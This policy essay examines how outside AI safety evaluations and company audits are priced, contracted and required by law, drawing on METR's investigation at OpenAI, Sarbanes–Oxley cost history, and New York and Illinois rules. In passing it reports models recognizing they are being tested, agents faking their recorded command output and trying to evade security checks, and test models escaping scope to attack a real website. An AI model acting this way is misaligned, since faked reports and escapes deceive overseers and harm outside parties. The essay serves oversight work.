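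OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning since GPT-5. Without that access, Apollo would have had only the scores and could not have reported a good result together with the reason for doubting it. Claude Opus 4.6 showed strong awareness of being tested, which made further experiments necessary, but Apollo had no time to run them.

Running the same test more often doesn't help, because the test itself is the problem. The evaluator has to design a more realistic one, check whether the model recognizes the new one too, and perhaps start again. In the Petri experiments described above, the most realistic version cost at least 18 times as much as an ordinary audit, counting only model use.

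It seems hard for an evaluator to quote a fixed fee in good faith when the model may recognize that it is being tested. If the evaluator finds strong evaluation awareness on day eight of twelve, it must either deliver a result it doesn't trust or keep working unpaid. Payment by stages suits the problem better. The contract could treat such a finding as the end of a stage, and the developer would pay for that stage once the evaluator delivers a short explanation of why the results are inconclusive. The parties could then agree on a separate price for new experiments, though the developer may decline to buy them with the release a few days away.

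### Two planned days that became six

The investigation at OpenAI followed an incident and had no release date, but it shows what extra time makes possible, because the investigators had to stop and write up their findings three times. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on frontier models. OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily, and the two sides negotiated the terms.

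METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July 2026. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed the day before for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added one about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time.

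| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Limit on model use, tokens per minute | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, later about 280 | 40 million | Nothing with confidence; the full set of agents' messages arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | What kinds of messages the agents sent and how they reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
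| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | How the agents' joint projects developed, and that some agents had faked the recorded output of their own commands |

After the first visit, METR told OpenAI that it could either assemble a broader set of data or have METR continue with the existing data and state the limitations. OpenAI chose the second option, which was faster. During the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and searched their transcripts for the senders of 15 that concerned the attack. They found only three of those senders. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected the rest and invited the team back. The investigators could not demand more time, but they could write in the draft that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI extended the work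 in response.

METR estimates that the team used about $400,000 in free credits. The three members spent six days on the premises, so model use came to roughly $22,000 per person-day, far more than their pay could plausibly have been. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had AI agents do most of the reading.

Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the team could absorb. The team ran twelve searches of the whole collection, each for a particular kind of behavior. For three of them, including the search for attempts to evade security checks, it had no time to read and use much of the analysis from the final round. The agents also made mistakes that the team was slow to catch. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More credits would not have solved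 this, because the team needed more time to read, which the developer can't supply.

A developer's rate limit, however, affects how quickly an evaluator can use the credits. At an assumed 2 million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts come to 2.6 billion tokens. Twelve passes over them would take 13 hours at the first limit of 40 million tokens a minute, and less than an hour and a half at the final limit. When an evaluator has only two days, the rate limit matters as much as the budget, and a contract should specify it.

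A fee based only on the six days on site would not have covered much of the writing and revision, which the investigators did elsewhere. The report came out on 26 August, four weeks after they first arrived. OpenAI sent back comments or redactions four times, once after five days. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the team had to paraphrase others.

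### The case for a fixed window

A developer that waits for an evaluator before releasing a model may lose sales to a competitor. Some of its staff also have to help the evaluator. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, spoke with nine researchers in some depth at an unusually busy time. Evaluators benefit from an end date too, because it lets them commit staff to the next customer. Elicitation has no natural end point, so somebody has to choose one.

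Fixed limits also make results comparable. If an evaluator spent three weeks trying to get the best performance from one model and a week on another, a gap in their scores might only reflect the extra two weeks. OpenAI advises keeping the tasks, scoring and budget the same when comparing models, and cites METR's time-horizon tests as a good example. When METR changed its tasks and software, it retested models under the new setup.

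However, this argument supports fixing the amount of work more than fixing the release date. An evaluator that always spends ten working days on a model can produce comparable scores whether it starts a month or two weeks before release. Late access makes scores harder to compare because the working time varies from model to model.

Evaluators reply that some questions take longer to answer than the time available before a release. Apollo has argued for placing evaluators inside the developer long before a release, and its new agreement with OpenAI gives six people four months. The investigation at OpenAI supports this argument. If it had ended as planned, the investigators would have drawn no confident conclusions and would not have learned that agents had faked command output, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

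How much a short testing window matters depends on the claim the developer wants to make. Ten days of testing can support a claim that one model did better than another under equal conditions, but not a claim that a model is unable to help with a cyberattack if scores were still rising when the evaluator stopped. A developer that needs assurance about a dangerous ability should therefore pay for an open-ended search or limit its public claim to what the evaluator had time to test.

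Evaluators aren't in a strong position to insist on this. METR acknowledges that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it was conscious that a difficult investigation could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected some judgment calls but stands by its substantive conclusions. One reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained that the team was far too small and the scope too narrow. Another complained that METR's future access and free tokens depend entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. These are outsiders' opinions, but METR does depend on OpenAI, and charging an hourly fee wouldn't change that because the developer would still control access.

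### Paying for containment

In the summer of 2026, evaluators found that models under test could do damage outside the test. OpenAI (2026) described two such cases in August. Britain's AI Security Institute had given agents internet access during simulated cyberattacks so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The tests started on 25 July, and the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour.

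Irregular had meant to keep its tests off the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected. An invented target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular paused the evaluations, notified those affected and began an audit.

In response, OpenAI promised to review how it and its evaluators agree on scope, isolate the tests, handle passwords and keys, monitor the models, decide when to stop and report incidents. An evaluator needs people and equipment for all of these. METR's security incidents have led to similar spending, though they involved human attackers rather than escaping models. After the theft of its key and a later campaign of probing, METR hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from a security firm. It also built a separate environment for its public applications.

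An evaluator pays for most of this whether it does one evaluation a year or twenty. Suppose two security specialists cost $15,000 a month each, or $360,000 a year together. An evaluator that does three jobs a year would have to add $120,000 to the price of each, more than the $90,000 expected cost of the invented evaluation at the start. With twelve jobs, it would have to add $30,000 to each. METR takes no fees from developers, so it has to raise the money from donors.

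Containment can also take time from the testing window. An evaluator loses days if it halts a test to investigate a possible escape or shuts down its own systems. When METR learned in May that attackers were targeting it, it turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data until it understood the extent of the campaign. A contract with a fixed window should say whether the window is paused during these interruptions and who pays the idle staff. Otherwise an evaluator has a financial reason to keep a test running despite a possible escape.

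## Price estimates for auditing a whole AI company

The costs described so far are for testing one model or investigating one incident. An audit of a whole company also covers models that only its staff use, its computer security, and how it decides whether a model is safe to release. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated prices for such audits, "with very high uncertainty".

The argument for auditing the whole company is that a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor may find that the main public product has good safeguards but never see an internal model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. A company may also protect its public service well but its training computers badly, and someone who steals a model from those computers can run it without the public product's safeguards. The auditor therefore has to examine the models and surrounding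 software, the computing hardware, and the company's governance, meaning who decides what and on what evidence.

### What the auditor sees and does at each level

How closely the auditor looks depends on the assurance level. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Length | Added access | Main work | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with and without safety filters; written statements from the company | Testing for dangerous abilities; interviewing key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
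| 2, moderate | Several months at least | Parts of the model's inner workings; samples of training records; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests; interviewing staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety and security | Monitoring models and computing continuously; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year |
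| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all the company's systems; its buildings and hardware | Inspecting sites without warning; taking hardware apart to look for tampering | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, most of the money pays for testing. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

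At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they spend much more time reading records and talking to staff. They also check that the model they tested is the one the public uses. They can catch sloppy practices and selective reporting of good results, but they still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is deliberately deceiving them.

At Level 3, the auditor takes much less on trust and may examine any system or decision. The price is annual because the auditor stays more or less continuously. Brundage and colleagues also require that someone other than the audited company pay at this level. Current practice falls short of that. Anthropic is paying Accenture's AI business, Faculty, directly to place evaluators inside the company, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), although Anthropic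 thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Level 4 is for cases where a powerful organization might go to great lengths to cheat. For example, it could be used to check that the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety. Much of its cost would come from having several teams that share no tools or staff check the same claims.

The developer's own costs rise too, since its staff have to find records, sit for interviews and set up secure access. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon. Their prices for levels 3 and 4 are therefore estimates for services that nobody could yet provide.

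### Where the figures come from

Brundage and colleagues don't explain how they reached their figures, and they give no team sizes, daily rates or past invoices. They cite two accounting studies beside the estimates. One is about companies' fear that an auditor who also works for a competitor will leak information, and the other is about how private US firms choose a level of assurance and what they pay accountants for it. These studies support the general point that more confidence costs more, but neither gives a price for an AI audit.

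The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the paper, campaigns for audits, so it has a reason to make them look affordable. According to Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, it doesn't plan to sell them, though Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for a few pilot audits. One of its donors, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and sees audits as a way to check that its customers meet its standards.

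Several other authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. They know better than most people what the work takes, but their employers could gain from a market for audits. It isn't clear whether that interest would push the estimates up or down. The paper notes that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim, so the figures aren't METR's or Apollo's own prices.

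### What the money would buy

AVERI's own budget provides a check on the figures. AVERI wants $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, which is about $464,000 per person per year, or roughly $10,000 for each of 46 working weeks. That covers pay, rent and other running costs at a small organization that hires people with the right skills. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. That is at most about £14,000 per technical employee per working week, though the money also pays for support staff and computing.

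If a level 1 audit needs five people at $10,000 per person-week, $300,000 pays for six weeks and $600,000 for twelve, which fits the stated length fairly well. A three-week audit at the bottom of the price range would cost $20,000 per person-week, so about half the fee would be left for computing, specialists or profit.

Computing could quickly use up that half. The three people who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents used about $400,000 in model credits, more than the lowest price for a whole level 1 audit. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have enough computing for their tests, but don't say whether the paper's price estimates include it. Developers comparing quotes would need to know, because paying separately for computing could double the bill.

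At level 2, $1 million pays for 100 person-weeks. Apollo's team at OpenAI, working full time, will use about the same number to check only four claims. A level 2 audit covers much more of a company's practices, so it probably costs well over $1 million.

For levels 3 and 4, $5 million a year pays for about 11 people. A team that size could plausibly follow one developer's major decisions, with little money left for specialist subcontractors, but it could not plausibly do the work of level 4. Three independent teams of ten would cost about $14 million a year, not counting data center inspections. The team size of ten is an assumption, but a single price range for both levels is hard to reconcile with the duplicated work that level 4 requires.

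Even these larger sums are small next to the revenue of a leading developer. Several US state laws on frontier AI place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a level 1 audit would cost 0.06% to 0.12% of revenue, a $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.2%, and a $5 million year of level 3 or 4 would cost 1%. With $10 billion in revenue, the same $5 million would be 0.05%. For a start-up earning $10 million a year, however, even the cheapest audit would cost 3% of revenue, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some small companies might give up on launching a product.

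### The forecast for the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Nobody can yet compare these estimates with a set of finished audits, but a similar forecast from 2003 has a known outcome. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires a public company's management to assess its internal controls and an outside accounting firm to report on them. Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as rules on who may approve a payment. Brundage and colleagues also compare an AI developer's safety and security measures to internal controls.

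The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had to estimate the cost. Eight organizations objected to its first estimate, and Intel said it was too low by a factor of at least 100. One objector called the estimates "completely incorrect", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Few of the critics offered figures of their own, and none offered a figure that would fit companies of every size.

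In its final rules, the SEC (2003) raised the estimate to an average of 383 hours per company for each annual report. It assumed that a company's own staff would do three quarters of the work at $200 an hour and outside professionals would do the rest at $300, for a total of about $86,000. Quarterly updates and foreign companies' heavier use of outside professionals raised the average to $91,000 per company, or $1.24 billion in total.

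The 383 hours are an average over three years. The SEC assumed that the work would fall by 75% after the first year, which works out to 766 hours in the first year and about 192 in each of the next two. The first year would cost roughly $182,000.

The SEC left the accounting firm's report out of its estimate, apart from half an hour for filing it. It explained that the Act itself required the report and that a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would set the standard for it. It also left out indirect costs, such as companies deciding not to sell shares in the United States. The SEC acknowledged both omissions and said it had little data.

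Companies' own forecasts were much higher, and they kept rising. Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance executives, surveyed 83 companies in May 2003 and found that they expected to spend about 6,000 staff hours on average. By January 2004 the forecast was about 15,000 hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2004). The average cost forecast rose from $1.93 million in January 2004 to $3.14 million in July.

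### What companies paid

The first year of Sarbanes-Oxley (SOx) compliance cost an average of $4.36 million at the 217 companies that FEI surveyed in March 2005, according to Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates*. That was 39% more than companies had forecast in July 2004, less than a year before the deadline, and more than twice the January 2004 forecast.

The July forecast was too low mainly because companies underestimated what they would pay outside firms. They spent $1.34 million on their own staff and $1.72 million on consultants, software and other suppliers, which leaves about $1.3 million for the accounting firms. The supplier costs were 66% above the forecast, and the accounting firms' fees were 58% above it. These figures imply that the forecast for companies' own staff was about $1.28 million, only 5% too low.

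Costs then fell for three years. PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006) gives an average of $3.8 million for fiscal year 2005. Later FEI surveys put the average at $2.9 million for 2006, and FEI (2008) reports $1.7 million for 2007.

| Fiscal year | Companies surveyed | Average revenue | Average section 404 cost | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 217 | $5.0 billion | $4.36 million | 0.087% |
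| 2005 | 238 | Not available | $3.8 million | Not available |
| 2006 | 200 | $6.8 billion | $2.9 million | 0.043% |
| 2007 | 185 | $4.7 billion | $1.7 million | 0.036% |

In the last two rows, the cost figures cover only companies with a market value above $75 million, while the revenue figures cover all companies in the survey, so the shares are approximate.

In 2007, the oversight board replaced its first standard for these audits with Auditing Standard No. 5. According to an article in CFO, the new standard encourages auditors to start with the biggest risks and work down, and is meant to reduce the cost. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) also defined "material weakness", the kind of fault that prevents management from calling its controls effective.

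The average cost fell by 41% in the first year under the new standard, but not all of the drop was due to the standard. Companies in the 2007 survey had about 31% less revenue than those in the 2006 survey, and cost as a share of revenue fell by only about 15%. Smaller companies usually pay a larger share of their revenue because some of the work is the same at any size, so the real saving was probably between 15% and 41%. Costs had also fallen by a third in the two years before the change.

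Total audit fees rose slightly in 2007, to an average of $3.6 million. The same firm audits a company's controls and its accounts and can record many of the same hours under either heading, so the section 404 figures may overstate what companies saved. FEI's members pay these fees, so they have a reason to emphasize the cost.

Evidence on quality is thinner. FEI found that more companies saw benefits from the audits in 2007, but this is the companies' own opinion. Brundage and colleagues cite a report in which an oversight board found deficiencies in 40% of the audits it reviewed for 2022. That is a poor result for a mature, well-paid profession, but it comes 15 years after the change and can't show whether the cheaper standard was to blame.

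### Why the forecast was too low

Excluding accounting firms' fees, large companies in the survey spent about $3.06 million in the first year, about 17 times the SEC's first-year figure of about $182,000. Comparing the $4.36 million they paid with the SEC's $91,000 gives a factor of 48, but the $4.36 million includes those fees and the $91,000 is not the SEC's first-year figure.

Company size explains some of the remaining difference. The SEC averaged across more than 13,000 companies, including 3,820 that used the simpler form for small businesses, while the surveyed companies had average revenue of $5 billion. The SEC expected large companies to pay far more than the average and had received estimates of thousands of hours for some of them. Its average was of little use to a large company planning its budget, and it probably overstated the cost for many small ones.

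The SEC also overestimated how quickly costs would fall as companies gained experience. It assumed a 75% drop after the first year, but in FEI's surveys costs fell by about 13% in the second year and were still only 61% below the first-year level in the fourth. The published averages cover different groups of companies each year, but that can't plausibly explain the gap between 13% and 75%.

The most important reason may be that nobody knew what the auditors would require. The SEC published its estimate before the oversight board adopted its first standard for these audits in 2004. FEI had warned that companies and their auditors could only guess at the effect on audit fees until the rules were final. Accounting fees were one of the two items that companies underestimated most in July 2004. The other was spending on consultants and software, which partly depends on what the auditor will accept.

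The problem recurred with smaller companies, which had to comply later. The consulting firm Lord & Benoit projected that the accounting firm's report would cost them an extra $24,750 on average. The article in CFO questioned the figure because it was based on fees paid by about 5,500 larger companies and didn't account for the new standard.

### Whether AI audits will become cheaper

The AI estimates share this weakness. Brundage writes that the paper provides "only a vision" and that real auditing standards need much more detail. AVERI helped write a first set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, which he calls an early "bronze standard". Until auditors know how many interviews, records and tests are enough at level 2, "$1 million or more" can't be much better than an informed guess.

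The estimates also appear to cover only the auditor's work. In the first year of section 404, companies spent about $3.35 in total for every dollar they paid their accounting firms. At the same ratio, a $1 million level 2 AI audit would cost the developer about $3.4 million, or 0.7% of revenue at the $500 million threshold. The ratio could easily differ, since an AI developer may already keep much of the evidence an auditor wants, but a budget that covers only the auditor's fee will be too small.

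Brundage and colleagues think prices could fall as auditors automate more of the work and spread the cost of their initial infrastructure over many audits. Section 404 costs support the second reason. In the second year, spending on consultants and software fell by 22.7%, while internal staff time fell by 11.8% and accounting firms' fees by 13%. One would expect this if companies had to pay outsiders to document their controls only once.

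AI auditors will probably save less by reusing earlier work, because developers replace their models every few months, while a rule about approving payments can stay the same for years. An auditor can reuse much of its work on slow-moving matters, such as governance and security, which Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing once or twice a year. But it has to repeat most of the testing for each new model.

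Automation already helps auditors read records, but people still have to check the results, as the investigators at OpenAI found. The savings will depend on how much of the AI agents' work auditors can safely leave unchecked, which should be less at the upper levels, where auditors have to rule out deception.

Prices could also rise. As the consequences of missing a problem grow, auditors may need to spend more on computing, which Brundage and colleagues think could cancel out the savings. Skilled people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people specialize full-time in outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and Kahn says the companies under audit often lure them away with lucrative offers. Funding is growing faster than people can be trained. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions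 in all of 2024, but it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC.

Brundage hopes to ease the shortage by forming teams from accounting firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities. That should make level 1 and 2 audits possible for most leading developers, but not necessarily cheap, because large accounting and security firms charge commercial rates.

A developer commissioning its first whole-company audit should therefore avoid signing a multi-year contract at one annual price. The first year of section 404 cost 2.6 times as much as the fourth, so companies paying a single price based on the first year would have overpaid for most of the contract. It would be more sensible to pay for the first audit in stages, record the hours each part takes, and use them to price the parts the auditor will repeat.

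## Audits required by law in New York City and Illinois

Developers have bought outside audits voluntarily so far, but lawmakers have begun to require them. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens job applicants, and it requires little more than one calculation from the auditor. From 2028, an Illinois law will require auditors to judge whether the largest AI developers comply with its safety rules, a much vaguer task. Under both laws, the companies pay the auditor and the government doesn't set the price.

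### One calculation for hiring tools

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer can commission the audit, or the tool's vendor can commission one for all its customers.

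The central figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 150 of 500 men and 90 of 400 women, the selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

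The auditor repeats this for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex and race, which makes 23 rates at most. The city's rules let the auditor leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating that law.

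An auditor can sell this work at a listed price because the result hardly affects the effort. An impact ratio of 0.5 takes no longer to compute than one of 0.95, and the law doesn't require the auditor to explain it. Another week of work wouldn't change the answer, as it might with elicitation. The main uncertainty is the state of the employer's records, and the auditor can limit that by requiring the data in a set format.

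In an invented example, an audit normally takes three days at $2,000 a day, but one customer in five has messy records that add two days. The expected cost is $6,000 + 0.2 × $4,000 = $6,800. An auditor who charges that price loses $3,200 on a messy job and makes it up over four ordinary jobs, which each earn $800 above cost. By comparison, the evaluator in the opening example lost $90,000 on a long job.

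Sharing an audit lowers the cost further. The rules allow an audit to pool data from several employers, and an employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. But pooling can hide a disparity at one employer. For example, suppose two employers each screen 500 men and 500 women, and both pass 100 of the men. One passes 50 women, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.5. The other passes 100 women, for a ratio of 1. The pooled ratio is 0.75.

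The audits also provide little certainty for their price. Suppose the group with the highest pass rate passes at 30%. If the tool passes five applicants from another group of only 20, that group's rate is 25%, and the ratio between the two rates is 0.83. If it passes four, the ratio is 0.67. An auditor judging whether the tool was fair would ask for more data, examine how the tool reaches its scores and check whether the scores predict good work. The law requires none of this, and it doesn't cover age or disability.

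### What employers did with the law

Few employers have published audits. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether their software counts as a hiring tool under it. An outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or is hiding one.

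Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that New York City's law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The calculations may cost little, but someone still has to persuade the vendor and the employer to hand over the records.

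Enforcement was weak too. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, and it received only two in the law's first two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place.

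A low price did not produce wide compliance. If nobody checks, an employer saves money by skipping even a cheap audit, and publishing a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. Employers also have little reason to pay more for a careful auditor, because the calculation is well defined and any competent auditor should get the same table from the same data.

### The audit in Illinois

Section 10(d) of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) requires each "large frontier developer" to retain an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The term covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

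The developer chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, so the auditor cannot own shares in the developer. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. For the auditor's individual staff, the Act requires only that the report disclose any conflicts of interest.

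The auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The section also requires a report with each new model, regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and truthful public statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't cover safety incident reporting, which falls under another section.

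The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or banning note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods, list the staff involved and include the lead auditor's signature.

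The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that does not get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### What Illinois leaves to the contract

The Act sets no price or time limit for an audit, and no due date for the report. The developer's 30 days to publish the report start when it receives it, so the report of an audit that begins late in 2028 could be published well into 2029. If the auditor needs longer than planned, the contract alone determines who pays for the extra time.

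The Act lists what the developer must do, but the list doesn't determine how much checking is enough. Suppose a developer's framework contains 60 commitments, and an auditor needs a day and a half to check each one. At $2,000 a day, checking them all costs $180,000, and checking a sample of 20 costs $60,000. Either audit could conclude that the developer has "substantially complied", as long as the report describes the method. The developer also writes the framework, so it can make the audit cheaper by making fewer or vaguer commitments.

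Checking truthfulness is even harder to price. An auditor could compare a developer's public statements about a model's risks with the company's own test results, which might take a few days. But if those tests were poor, the auditor would find out only by testing the model, which brings uncertainty about elicitation. The Act doesn't specify which approach is required, and it provides for access to "materials" without mentioning models or staff.

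The auditor is supposed to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial records, but those for frontier AI are at an early stage, and the Act doesn't create a body to write them. The SEC's forecast for Section 404 went wrong partly because nobody yet knew what auditors would require, and developers budgeting for Illinois audits in 2028 face similar uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 for the most limited company-wide audit and $1 million or more for the next level, and the Act's wording could fit either.

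A developer that skipped its first audit would owe at most $1 million for that violation, which could be less than the audit would have cost. A well-known company is unlikely to do this because of the bad publicity and the higher maximum penalty for later violations. But the penalty does little to prevent a superficial audit, since a developer has complied once it has a signed report with the required contents.

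The ban on tying payment to results also makes payment by stages harder to arrange. The Act appears to forbid a contract that pays an extra $200,000 whenever the auditor finds a serious fault, because the amount would depend on the results. A developer could not promise a bonus for a clean report either. Tying further payment to the work would be safer, for example by agreeing on a daily rate for any question still open after 60 days, whatever the likely answer.

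Hourly charges, capped fees and fixed fees all fit the rule, but a fixed fee puts the auditor at a disadvantage because the developer controls much of what slows the work. If reading documents on site without notes lengthened a 90-day audit by a quarter, the extra 22.5 days would cost the auditor $45,000. An auditor on a fixed fee should have the contract list the security rules and set a price for any that the developer adds later.

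### The state's own charge

Large developers will also have to pay a fee to the state of Illinois. From 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin, Section 18 bars them from operating a frontier model there unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid the fee. The fee covers the cost of administering the Act, and none of it goes to the auditors. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security does most of the administration, which includes collecting incident reports, maintaining the list of developers and receiving redacted copies of the audits.

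Under Section 18(d), each large developer pays a levy equal to its pro rata share of the agency's estimated costs for the current year, plus any deficit from earlier years. The table gives a hypothetical example in which the developers pay equal shares.

| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | 5 | 6 |
| Estimated cost for the year | $2,000,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Deficit from the year before | None | $600,000 |
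| Total charged | $2,000,000 | $3,100,000 |
| Share of each developer | $400,000 | $516,667 |
| Actual cost for the year | $2,600,000 | $2,300,000 |

In 2027 the agency spends $600,000 more than it estimated. The state covers the shortfall and recovers it from the developers a year later. The sixth developer, which joined in 2028, pays $100,000 toward the 2027 shortfall, though it owed nothing that year. The Act doesn't specify whether the agency should exempt new developers from earlier shortfalls.

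The Act mentions only deficits, not surpluses, and the fees are nonrefundable unless otherwise indicated. When the agency spends $200,000 less than its estimate in 2028, it could use the surplus to reduce its next estimate, but Section 18(d) does not require it to. The developers therefore bear the risk of a low estimate and have no firm claim to the surplus from a high one. This protects the state's budget but gives the agency little reason to keep its costs down.

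The Act doesn't define "pro rata", which could also mean in proportion to size. If the five developers of 2027 had combined revenue of $50 billion and the smallest had $600 million, the smallest would pay $400,000 under equal shares, or about 0.07% of its revenue, and $24,000 under shares based on revenue.

### New York State's levy

New York State has a similar levy but no required audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report incidents and file a disclosure statement, which they renew every two years instead of annually.

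The state's Department of Financial Services will charge large developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the law, including indirect costs. The law doesn't mention estimates or past deficits, so it is unclear what happens when the department spends more than it collected.

The law also gives no formula for the shares. The office in charge may adopt rules to carry out the law, but in late November National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reminded developers to plan for the payments without giving an amount or method. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, the new office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 and expected to add more staff, so its costs are still uncertain. Even so, developers have to register by 1 January.

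The department's rule for cryptocurrency companies shows one way it could divide the bill. According to an article on Mondaq, each company's charge has two parts. The supervisory part depends on whether the company is small, medium or large, which stands in for how complex it is to supervise. The other part is an equal share of the remaining costs. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* lists two measures of size: the value of the currency a company holds for customers and the number of its transactions in New York.

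Suppose the department used this approach for six AI developers and total costs of $3 million. It might assign $1.8 million by size, charging two large developers $600,000 each, two medium ones $250,000 each and two small ones $50,000 each. Splitting the remaining $1.2 million equally would add $200,000 to each bill. The large developers would then pay $800,000 each, the medium ones $450,000 and the small ones $250,000, compared with $500,000 each under equal shares. The department would need a measure of size that suits AI, and revenue is the obvious one because the law already uses it.

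New York also funds evaluation outside the levy. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes the RAISE Act 2.0 bill, which would require a yearly safety audit by an outside body. The bill would also extend coverage to developers that had put over $1 billion into their models within three years.

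### Federal proposals of 2026

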